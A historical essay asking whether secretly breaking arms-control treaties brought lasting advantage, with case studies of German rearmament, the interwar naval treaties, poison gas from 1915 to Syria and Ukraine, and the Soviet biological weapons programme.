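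The cadre's value is harder to assess. Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated it, because Germany had no heavy weapons and, even with all its illegally trained men, could not have matched France's active army. He takes the secret research and testing more seriously. Richard Shuster's *German Disarmament After World War I*, according to the bookseller Tyrolia's description, argues that the inspectors did destroy Germany's ability to threaten Europe. That may well be right for the 1920s, but Germany could still have laid a foundation for later rearmament, which is all that Seeckt was trying to do.

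Germany did not win in 1940 by having more weapons, either. The figures below are approximate, and counts vary with what historians include.

| May 1940, western front | Germany | France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 135 | 150 |
| Tanks | 2,400 | 4,200 |
| Artillery pieces | 7,400 | 14,000 |
| Combat aircraft ready at the front | 2,600 | 1,450 |

More than half of the German tanks were light models with machine guns or small cannon. Germany led only in the air. The previous September its position had been worse, because most of the army was in Poland. Alfred Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, later told the Nuremberg tribunal that 23 German divisions had then faced about 110 French and British ones. He may have exaggerated, but the Allies clearly had the larger force in the west and did not use it.

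Germany won in 1940 largely by sending seven of its ten armoured divisions through the Ardennes forest while the best Allied troops advanced into Belgium. The secret schools may have helped, since officers who had worked with tanks at Kazan shaped how Germany used them. Heinz Guderian, who led the breakthrough at Sedan, had visited the Kazan school. But German officers also learned from British writings on tanks and from exercises at home with dummy vehicles, neither of which required a base in Russia.

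The best argument that secret cheating helped Germany is that it may have saved time. Britain and France were rearming by the late 1930s, so a Germany that had started from nothing in 1933 might have been ready only when its enemies were too. A head start of even two years could have mattered a great deal. But it was useful only because nobody acted between 1933 and 1936, when a few French divisions could have ended it. Secret cheating alone gave Germany a temporary advantage. A decisive one also required open rearmament, Allied inaction and a risky plan of attack, and even that did not last, because Britain fought on and the Soviet Union and the United States later joined it.

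### Why the great powers could limit battleships but not armies

While the inspectors were at work in Germany, the victors agreed to limit their own navies in the Washington treaty of 1922. Scharre and Lamberth name the wish to avoid a costly naval race as a primary motive. The treaty fixed the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with about 1.67 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. The United States abandoned 11 unfinished capital ships and turned two more into aircraft carriers.

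The Washington treaty of 1922 capped individual cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so the navies began to compete in cruisers instead of battleships. The London treaty of 1930 limited the total size of the cruiser fleets of the three largest navies and extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.

| Tonnage allowed | Capital ships (1922) | Aircraft carriers (1922) | Heavy cruisers (1930) | Submarines (1930) |
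|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 180,000 | 52,700 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 146,800 | 52,700 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 108,400 | 52,700 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | no limit | no limit |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | no limit | no limit |

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces for years and agreed on none. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that naval limits were different because of what each country could see without the other's help. A battleship was enormous, took years to build and usually stood in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long "from one source or another". If a country cheated, its rivals would have time to lay down ships of their own. The naval treaties provided for no inspectors, since none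 were needed.

Armies and air forces were different because much of what they depended on was dual-use. Conscription could turn civilians into soldiers within weeks, and a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Only inspectors inside the country could have checked limits on these forces, and France insisted on such inspections. Britain refused because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and ministers worried that if France saw "the nakedness of the land", it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The United States similarly worried that Japan would learn how weak American defences in the Philippines were. This problem is the transparency–security trade-off, in which inspections open enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that help an enemy.

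The explanation fits the number of ships well, but their size less well. In 1932 the Admiralty accepted that spies would miss small breaches of the tonnage limits, but wrongly thought that "large excess would be readily detected". Germany later accepted the 35,000-ton limit in an agreement with Britain, but in 1939 it launched the battleship Bismarck at about 41,000 tons. It declared the ship as 35,000 tons, and the Admiralty accepted the figure.

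### What the overweight cruisers were worth

An essay from the Hoover Institution calls the history of arms control "the history of violations" and includes the naval treaties, since Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union all bent or broke the later limits on shipbuilding. The Italian and Japanese cruisers are the clearest examples. Italy's four Zara-class ships each displaced well over 11,000 tons, against a limit of 10,000, and most of the extra weight was armour. British technicians discovered this in 1936, when an explosion forced one of the ships, Gorizia, into the dockyard at Gibraltar. Japan's Myōkō class also displaced around 11,000 tons. Japan declared its Mogami class at 8,500 tons, but the ships were about 2,500 tons heavier.

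An extra thousand tons made a cruiser somewhat tougher or better armed, but it did not change what a cruiser could do. In March 1941, off Cape Matapan in Greece, an aircraft torpedo stopped one of Italy's four Zara-class cruisers, and British battleships caught two others that turned back to help. The British fleet sank all three that night. Japan sometimes made its ships worse by fitting as many guns as possible on a limited hull. The Mogami-class cruisers had weak hulls and needed rebuilding. In 1934 the torpedo boat Tomozuru, one of a type small enough to escape the treaty limits, capsized in a storm because it was top-heavy.

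### Japan against the American shipyards

Many Japanese naval officers had resented the 60% ratio from the start. They believed Japan needed 70% of American strength to defeat a fleet that had crossed the Pacific, and considered the lower figure an insult. Johnson counts this unequal treatment among the reasons Japan turned against its wartime allies. Unlike Germany, Japan withdrew openly and by the rules. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice the Washington treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

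Japan had already begun designing the largest battleships ever built. It laid down the Yamato behind screens in November 1937. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. Its designers expected the United States to be slow to match it, because American battleships had to fit through the locks of the Panama Canal. Because of the secrecy, American intelligence greatly underestimated the ship for most of the war, but Japan gained little from this. The Yamato did not fire on enemy ships until October 1944, the same month American aircraft sank its sister ship, Musashi. American aircraft sank the Yamato the following April.

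Japan gained more from two aircraft carriers, Shōkaku and Zuikaku, which would have exceeded its treaty allowance. They were two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Japan then had ten carriers and the United States had seven or eight, only three of them in the Pacific. For several months Japan could attack almost anywhere between Hawaii and Ceylon, which would have been much harder with a treaty-sized fleet.

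But the treaties had restrained American shipyards too, and the United States could build far more warships than Japan. Until 1934 it had not built up to its allowance, so Japan's real strength was well above 60% of America's. Congress approved a larger navy in 1938 and in July 1940 voted to expand it by about 70%. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet would have about 70% of American tonnage at the end of 1941 but only 30% by 1944. This estimate helped persuade them to attack before Japan's relative strength declined.

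Between 1941 and 1944, Japan completed two new battleships. The United States completed ten, and also commissioned 17 large Essex-class carriers before Japan surrendered. Japan's withdrawal from the treaties was only partly responsible, because the fall of France influenced Congress's 1940 vote to expand the navy at least as much, and Congress would probably have abandoned any treaty limits by then. Still, leaving gave Japan at best a temporary advantage, and ended the only arrangement that had limited the navy of a much richer rival. Katō Tomosaburō, the admiral who led Japan's delegation in Washington, had accepted the 60% ratio because he thought Japan could not afford a building race with the United States.

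## Did using poison gas first bring a lasting advantage?

A country with a large chemical industry can have poison gas ready within months, faster than it could build a battleship. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments tried to ban gas shells before any army had them. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, in the Red Cross (ICRC) treaty archive, banned firing projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. It applied only in wars between its parties, and lapsed as soon as an outsider joined either side. Britain did not join until August 1907, according to diplomatic notes in its foreign ministry's treaty archive (FCDO, 1907). The United States never joined.

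On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. This kept to the wording of the 1899 Hague Declaration, which covered only projectiles. But poison was already unlawful in war under custom and under Article 23 of the Hague Regulations, as lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* points out, and Germany had accepted those rules too. The declaration's wording may not have influenced the choice of weapon, since Military History Online's *The Second Battle of Ypres* says the army used cylinders because it was short of artillery shells.

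### What Germany gained at Ypres

The German command had limited aims that day. It wanted to distract attention from troops leaving for the eastern front and to try out gas in the west, according to History of War's *Second battle of Ypres, 22 April-25 May 1915*. The historian Stuart Robson counts eleven departing divisions. An earlier attempt with tear gas, at Bolimów in Poland that January, had failed because the chemical froze.

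The chlorine worked far better than the command expected. About 160 tons of it, according to the Canadian War Museum's *The Second Battle of Ypres and the first chlorine gas attack* (2015), drifted over French and Algerian soldiers who had no masks. The survivors fled, leaving a gap about seven kilometres wide. German infantry in primitive respirators advanced cautiously for three kilometres and halted. *The Second Battle of Ypres, 1915* explains that they had no reserves because the command had thought a major breakthrough inconceivable. Canadian and British troops filled the gap, and held on when the Germans gassed the Canadians two days later. After a month of fighting, Germany had gained some useful high ground but had not taken Ypres.

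Germany's gas attack at Ypres was an experiment. With a few divisions in reserve, Germany could probably have taken the town, but a bigger victory seems less likely. The gas went only where the wind took it, and the troops had already waited more than a week for the right wind. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the General Staff, doubted that gas would work and had other uses for divisions that would have sat idle until the weather changed. Beyond the reach of the cloud, the attackers would still have faced machine guns, and the Allies could bring up fresh troops by rail.

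The French army also had a warning. About a week before the attack a German private, August Jäger, crossed the lines, described the cylinders and showed his captors the mouth pad he carried as protection. French commanders did little about it. (A German court convicted him of treason in 1932, after a French general had named him in print.)

When first use reveals a weapon, as it did with gas, the lead in the timing test is the time that others need to respond. Allied soldiers had crude cotton masks within days and better ones by the summer. Britain released its own chlorine at Loos on 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres, though some of it blew back over British trenches. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army in France, had objected to gas because he expected the enemy to copy it and, since the wind there usually blows from the west, to use it far more often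 than Germany could.

Germany got a longer lead from mustard gas, which burns the skin, so a mask alone did not protect against it. Germany first fired mustard shells in July 1917. The French began using them in June 1918 and the British that September. Germany therefore was the only side with mustard gas for its whole spring offensive of 1918, but the offensive failed. Gas did more damage where masks were bad. By the usual estimates, it killed roughly 90,000 soldiers, more than half of them Russian. At Caporetto in October 1917, German gas shells killed hundreds of Italians in a single valley and helped to break the front.

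### The Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war however an army delivered it, including from cylinders. It also banned germ warfare, but it left stockpiles legal and provided for no inspections or penalties. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others joined on condition that they could use gas against any country outside the Protocol and any enemy that used it first, so in effect they promised only not to use it first against other members. The United States signed but did not ratify the Protocol until 1975, and Japan did not ratify it until 1970.

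This is usually counted as the Protocol's great weakness, and it was for countries without gas. Between countries that had gas, the arrangement was more stable than it looks because it didn't depend on trust. Each kept a stock ready to retaliate, so neither side had much to gain by using gas first.

### Why Germany did not use its nerve agents

The main European powers did not gas each other's troops in the Second World War, although Germany had a much better reason to break the rule than in 1915. Its chemists had discovered two nerve agents, tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938, which were far deadlier than any gas of the previous war. By 1945 Germany had about 12,000 tons of tabun, and its enemies had no nerve agents.

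Germany didn't know that it alone had nerve agents. In May 1943 Hitler asked Otto Ambros, a director of the chemical company IG Farben, what the Allies had. Ambros replied that they probably had nerve agents too, since related research had been public for decades and American journals had stopped discussing it. The Americans were in fact keeping quiet about insecticides. That same month a captured German chemist described a nerve agent to British interrogators, but intelligence officers took no notice. The Allies didn't learn that Germany had nerve agents until their troops captured shells filled with them in April 1945.

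The Allies had no nerve agents, but they had plenty of mustard gas and, from about 1943, far more bombers than Germany. Churchill had announced in May 1942 that if Germany gassed the Russians, Britain would gas German cities. Britain had issued some 38 million masks to civilians before the war, while Germany never had enough. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, said at Nuremberg that some Nazi leaders wanted to use nerve agents in late 1944, but that sensible army officers considered it insane because of what would happen to German cities.

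Gas was also of little use to German commanders while they were winning, as their tests in the Soviet Union had led them to expect. A persistent gas contaminates ground the attacker wants to cross, and the German army still moved most of its supplies by horse. By 1944, when Germany was on the defensive, gas would have been more useful. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American troops in the Normandy landings, later wrote that even a little gas on Omaha Beach could have made his troops lose their foothold there. If Germany had used nerve agents first, it might have had a large success for a few days and then faced gas attacks on cities it could no longer defend.

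Moral objections explain little of why Germany and Britain did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. The Nazis murdered millions of Jews in gas chambers, and British ministers planned in 1940 to gas any German troops who landed. The best evidence that something besides fear of retaliation mattered comes from the Pacific. The United States was not bound by the Geneva Protocol, and by 1945 Japan could barely have retaliated. President Roosevelt still reportedly rejected a proposal to gas the Japanese garrison on Iwo Jima, where nearly 7,000 Americans died taking the island.

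### Enemies who could not reply

Governments were much less restrained when they fought an enemy without gas.

| War | User of gas | Party to the Geneva Protocol then? | Outcome for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco, 1920s | Spain | no | won, with a large French army |
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy | yes | won in seven months |
| China, 1937–45 | Japan | no | lost to the Allies |
| Yemen, 1963–67 | Egypt | yes | withdrew |
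| Iran, 1983–88 | Iraq | yes | ceasefire near the old border |

Italy began dropping mustard gas in December 1935, when an Ethiopian counter-attack was going well. Many Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot, and hardly any had masks. Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League of Nations in June 1936, and the League lifted its economic sanctions on Italy the following month. Gas sped up the Italian victory and probably saved Italian lives. But Italy would very likely have won anyway, because it had nearly half a million men and hundreds of aircraft, while Ethiopia had almost no aircraft.

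Japan's conduct is more informative because the same army fought both the Chinese and the Americans. It used gas against Chinese troops many times, including at Yichang in October 1941, where the gas helped stop them from recapturing the city. It almost never used gas against the Americans. Roosevelt warned in June 1942 that the United States would retaliate if Japan kept gassing the Chinese.

In most of these wars, the side that used gas was much stronger than its opponent, so its victories are weak evidence that gas decided the outcome. Egypt's failure in Yemen suggests that gas can't save a bad campaign even when only one side has it.

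### How much did Iraq gain?

Iraq is the best case for the view that a country can benefit from using gas. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, but by 1983 it was on the defensive against a country with about three times its population. Iran sent large infantry forces, often poorly equipped, across open ground and marshes. Iraq used mustard gas against them from 1983, and in 1984 it became the first country to use a nerve agent in battle. Gas killed perhaps 5,000 Iranians at the time and injured tens of thousands, leaving many with permanent lung damage.

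United Nations specialists confirmed the attacks in March 1984, more than four years before the war ended. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons that month but did not name Iraq until 1986. The United States, the Soviet Union, France and the Arab monarchies all preferred Iraq's survival to an Iranian victory, and several of them kept helping Iraq. Iran could not retaliate with chemical weapons for most of the war. Under the timing test, detection was quick, but the states with the power to respond did not want to.

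Iraq's use of gas did not stop Iran from capturing the Faw peninsula in February 1986 and holding it for two years. In April 1988 Iraq retook Faw in about 35 hours, using nerve agents and heavy bombardment, and it won four more large battles that summer. In March it had gassed the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja, killing about 5,000 people, mostly civilians. Many people in Tehran feared that the missiles then hitting the city would carry gas next, and a large part of the population left. Iran accepted a ceasefire in July.

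But by 1988 Iraq also had several times as many working tanks as Iran, control of the air, a retrained army and American satellite intelligence. Gas probably helped Iraq avoid defeat in the middle years of the war and win its last offensives faster and with fewer losses. This advantage lasted about five years, much longer than Germany's at Ypres, but it was not decisive, because the war ended with the border roughly where it had been in 1980. Iraq also could not carry the advantage over to a stronger enemy. In 1991 it had thousands of chemical munitions but did not fire them at the American-led coalition, which had warned of severe retaliation. UN inspectors then supervised the destruction of Iraq's stocks, and in 2003 the belief that it had kept some was the main public reason for the invasion that overthrew its government.

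### A ban on having the weapon

The Iraqi attacks helped persuade governments that a promise not to use chemical weapons first was inadequate. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, and so gives up the right to retaliate in kind. Police may still use tear gas, but it is banned as a method of warfare. The convention has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

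A state that gives up the right to retaliate depends more on knowing what weapons others have. Each party must declare its weapons and the factories that made them, and destroy both while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague watch. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, since much of the industry has both civilian and military uses. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia and the United States held most of it, and both missed the final deadline of 2012. Albania had missed an earlier deadline, reportedly because its incinerator burned out. Russia announced that it had finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last munition in July 2023. The late countries gained no visible advantage from the delay, which was due to the cost and difficulty of burning old weapons safely.

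Declarations don't expose a state that leaves something out, so the negotiators added the challenge inspection, which lets any party demand that the OPCW search any site in another party's territory. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme* explains that the search must go ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council's 41 member states vote to stop it. The accused state can't refuse. To balance transparency against security, the negotiators let it cover up sensitive equipment, negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter, and wait up to 108 hours after they land before letting them inside the site.

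In nearly thirty years, no state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Convention, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo, but neither requested an inspection. Doing so is risky because the accuser has to name a site, which may expose its spies, and if the accused state has removed the evidence in time, the inspection will seem to clear it. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. Some officials have worried that states will stop fearing these inspections if nobody ever requests one, and Syria's behaviour supports that concern.

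### Syria's hidden bombs

Syria joined the Convention under threat. On 21 August 2013 its army fired sarin rockets into Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus, and killed about 1,400 people. The United States prepared to bomb, Russia proposed disarmament instead, and Syria acceded on 14 September. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships took away in 2014. The OPCW has verified that all of these chemicals and 27 declared production facilities were destroyed.

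President Bashar al-Assad's government kept some of its weapons and went on using gas. It attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017 and Douma, in Ghouta, with chlorine in April 2018. The United States bombed Syrian targets after each attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that Washington and its allies should have asked for an inspection in 2018, and questions their choice of one target. A few months before the April bombing, OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah, one of the sites hit, and found nothing forbidden. An inspection would have been lawful and would have cost little. But inspectors could have found hidden bombs only if the accusers knew where to send them, and later discoveries suggest that the accusers didn't.

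Instead, governments set up new investigations outside the challenge procedure. In 2020 an OPCW team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had. Syria declared nothing more, and in 2021 it lost its vote and other rights in the organisation.

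Cheating gave Assad a way to terrorise people out of places that were hard to storm. The rebels in Douma agreed to leave within about a day of the chlorine attack, though they were already surrounded and under heavy bombing. He also avoided the larger American attack threatened in 2013 by handing over only part of his arsenal. Russian air power and Iranian-backed troops did much more to keep him in office, and the hidden weapons did not keep him in power when rebels advanced on Damascus in December 2024.

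The new government let inspectors in, and in May 2026 they discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets that earlier inspectors had missed, some of the type used at Ghouta (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Syria then declared another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used in making nerve agents. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July, and in August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014, according to a briefing in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The Syrian state news agency reported that inspectors identified more suspected equipment in early November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*), and it announced on 26 November that Syria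 had destroyed a first chemical missile (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

The search is far from over. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that, as of late May, Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others might have been involved, and inspectors had visited just over 20. Of 26 open questions about the original declaration, 19 remained. At one place near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared. Israeli air strikes and the war with Iran had interrupted the work. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration ever to be possible. For twelve years, inspectors could tell that Assad's declaration was false but could not find the missing weapons, and they could search properly only after the government changed.

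### Russia and the war in Ukraine

Russia destroyed its declared stock of chemical weapons in 2017. In March 2018 two men whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former spy, in the English city of Salisbury. They used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet scientists. Skripal survived, but a woman who later came across the poison died. In 2020 European laboratories found a similar agent in the blood of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings. Either it kept some of the agent undeclared or it made more, and inspections of the declared stock would not have revealed which. The quantities involved are useful for assassination but too small to affect a war.

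Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used tear gas or other toxic chemicals on the battlefield, according to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters report in Dunya News. In one case in September 2024, a drone dropped a grenade into a trench. Ukrainian investigators collected samples, and laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed that the samples contained CS, a common tear gas. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy said the Ukrainian findings rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. The laboratory results don't depend on any post, though on their own they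 can't prove who dropped the grenade.

Western intelligence services believe Russian troops use the gas to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then shoot them in the open. That is a tactical gain, since soldiers in a good trench are hard to hit. The gas has not produced a breakthrough, and Ukrainian soldiers with working masks can stay in their trenches.

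## What did the Soviet Union gain from its secret biological weapons programme?

It is hard to name anything the Soviet Union achieved with its biological weapons that it could not have achieved without them. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had approved a huge expansion of its own germ-weapons programme, and the programme ran for another twenty years. For most of that time no foreign government could prove that the programme existed, and when proof arrived nobody punished the Soviet Union. The American Enterprise Institute cited this case in arguing against an AI pause.

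### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme and destroy its stocks. The weapons had worked in large tests over the Pacific, but American commanders had little use for them. Germs take days to make anyone ill, and the wind can carry them back over the attacker's own troops. The United States could also retaliate with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that germ weapons could give small countries a cheap way to kill on a nuclear scale, so a superpower would be better off if nobody developed them.

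Nixon gave up American germ weapons without asking for anything in return, so the United States would probably have had none in the 1970s even without a treaty. People tend to leave this out when they cite the Soviet case as an example of a treaty that disarmed only the side that obeyed it.

Britain had also given up its programme, and in 1969 it proposed a treaty on germ weapons alone. Until then, diplomats had negotiated about germs and gas together. The arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Moscow opposed the idea until 1971 and then settled the final text with Washington. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection.

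Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans members from ever developing, making, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes" (quoted in U.S. State Department, 2025). It also bans weapons designed to deliver them. Article II obliged members to destroy what they had or turn it to peaceful use. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

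Because Article I depends on purpose, a laboratory may grow a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. American officials doubted that inspectors could tell the difference, and Soviet officials did not want foreigners in their laboratories. The United States accepted a treaty it could not verify because it thought germ weapons had little military value. It therefore did not expect a violation to be "militarily significant", the term Paul Nitze later used.

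### How a biochemist sold the programme to the army

The Soviet army had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was stagnating. Some Defence Ministry officials saw no need for it in a country with nuclear weapons, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Zilinskas credits the programme's revival mainly to Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of it, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and politically well-connected biochemist.

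Ovchinnikov wanted to rescue Soviet biology. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and biologists could not openly teach the subject until 1964. Meanwhile, Western laboratories were learning to move genes between organisms. Ovchinnikov seems to have decided that only the armed forces would pay for the Soviet Union to catch up. He supposedly said that the party would not fund ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is unsure whether the remark is genuine. But nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate, and several said he had no personal interest in weapons.

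Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971. A secret edict ordered the military work. A public-facing programme followed in 1974 and applied gene-splicing techniques to Soviet medicine, farming and industry. That same year, Western scientists paused some of their own gene-splicing experiments.

### Did Moscow believe that Washington was cheating too?

Soviet weapons scientists had to attend briefings at which KGB officers told them that the United States still had an offensive biological weapons programme. The usual story was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the tour was superficial.

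An American deception operation may have added to the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that a covert offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year, shortly before the Soviet decision.

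Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish", but concludes from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that it did not influence the decision. He also notes that the Central Committee papers now available never mention it, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about what anyone believed in 1971.

Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended. But military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals win funding, and a sceptical official had no way to check. Inspections might have helped here too, because the United States was keeping its word but could not prove it.

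### How big was Biopreparat?

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business but took orders from the 15th Directorate of the General Staff. People living near its institutes were told that the work was civilian, which was true of about 15% of it. Many employees were told that they were developing defences against an American attack. Only a few were cleared to know that the work was offensive, although Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, later suggested that anyone but a child could have guessed.

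Estimates of the programme's size vary because people count different things. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea, for the whole programme, which included parts of three ministries as well as Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, said Biopreparat alone had about 40 sites and more than 30,000 employees, and put the whole programme's workforce at about 60,000.

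The larger staff figures include guards, maintenance workers and people making ordinary medicines. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, only about 30 of 4,200 employees were cleared to know its full purpose. The people knowingly designing weapons must have numbered far fewer than 60,000, but Zilinskas still considers the Soviet programme by far the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

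### What were the weapons for?

The new programme was meant to use genetic engineering to produce germs better suited to war than natural ones. By 1990, after nearly two decades of work, some engineered germs had passed their tests, but according to Leitenberg the stockpile still consisted of older, unmodified strains.

The Soviet air force could deliver these weapons with medium bombers, which could reach Europe and China but no part of the United States except Alaska. Alibek claimed that the Soviet Union had also prepared germ warheads for missiles aimed at American cities. Leitenberg reports that there is no evidence of such warheads, and American intelligence agencies reportedly don't believe they existed.

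It is unclear how the Soviet armed forces planned to use their biological weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked the former scientists they interviewed, but none had been senior enough to see the plans. Some guessed from conversations with military colleagues that the weapons were meant for the survivors of a nuclear war, or for ports and airfields behind NATO's front line. Many thought the target was China, whose enormous population worried Soviet generals after the border fighting of 1969.

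Interviews with Soviet planners do not answer the question either. In the early 1990s American researchers interviewed senior officers and analysts about Soviet strategy and published the results in two volumes. Zilinskas found that neither volume contains the word "biology" or "biological". He attributes this to secrecy, since only a few people on the General Staff seem to have known about the programme when it began. He may well be right, but officers who did not know about the weapons could hardly have planned a campaign around them.

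Even so, there are good reasons to regard the programme as a grave threat. Zilinskas argues that NATO was poorly prepared for a germ attack, and that an unexpected weapon could have given the Soviet Union an advantage in recovering from a nuclear war. The Soviet Union also kept at least seven or eight factories in reserve that could begin mass production within a year of an order. Keeping them would make little sense unless somebody seriously considered using the weapons, since retaliation in kind can't have been the purpose after the United States had destroyed its own stock.

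By keeping its biological weapons secret, the Soviet Union gave up their value as a deterrent, as Zilinskas accepts. The United States could not be deterred by weapons it didn't know about, and the Soviet government could not threaten to use them without admitting that it had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. The remaining benefit was surprise in a war, but the effects would have taken days to appear, and NATO could have responded with nuclear weapons. If the war was already nuclear, infecting the survivors would not have given the Soviet Union a meaningful victory.

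The programme endangered millions of people and brought no advantage that historians have been able to identify. The Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war or won a concession with them. A surprise attack might have helped it in a long war in Europe or against China, and nobody can rule this out because no such war took place.

The Soviet Union already had its older germ weapons when the treaty took effect in 1975, so it started with a lead over the United States. That lead lasted about 14 years, until the Soviet Union began destroying the stockpile in late 1989, but it was in a type of weapon that the United States had decided it did not want. The modified germs were ready only in about 1990, after a senior scientist had exposed the programme.

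Soviet biologists were probably the clearest beneficiaries. Ovchinnikov's institute and four others in the Academy of Sciences shared in the work, which came with generous funding. They got equipment and staff that the party might never have given them for medical research alone.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax into the air. At least 66 Soviet citizens died, the largest known loss of life from the programme after 1972.

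Officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated medical records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes. In 1988 Soviet health officials presented the meat explanation in the United States, where several scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city to check. The researchers worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979 and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Farm animals had died in villages further along the same line. Contaminated meat would have been very unlikely to produce that pattern. The team published the result in 1994.

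### From suspicion to admission

Reports of the outbreak reached the West within months, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow to explain. Soviet diplomats repeated the meat story and complained that the Americans were damaging the Convention. Washington formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty in January 1984, but it lacked proof. Satellite photographs of a laboratory could not show what its staff were growing. The Reagan administration had also hurt its credibility by accusing the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for "yellow rain" attacks in South-East Asia. The evidence for those attacks was later discredited, and some of the yellow material turned out to be bee droppings.

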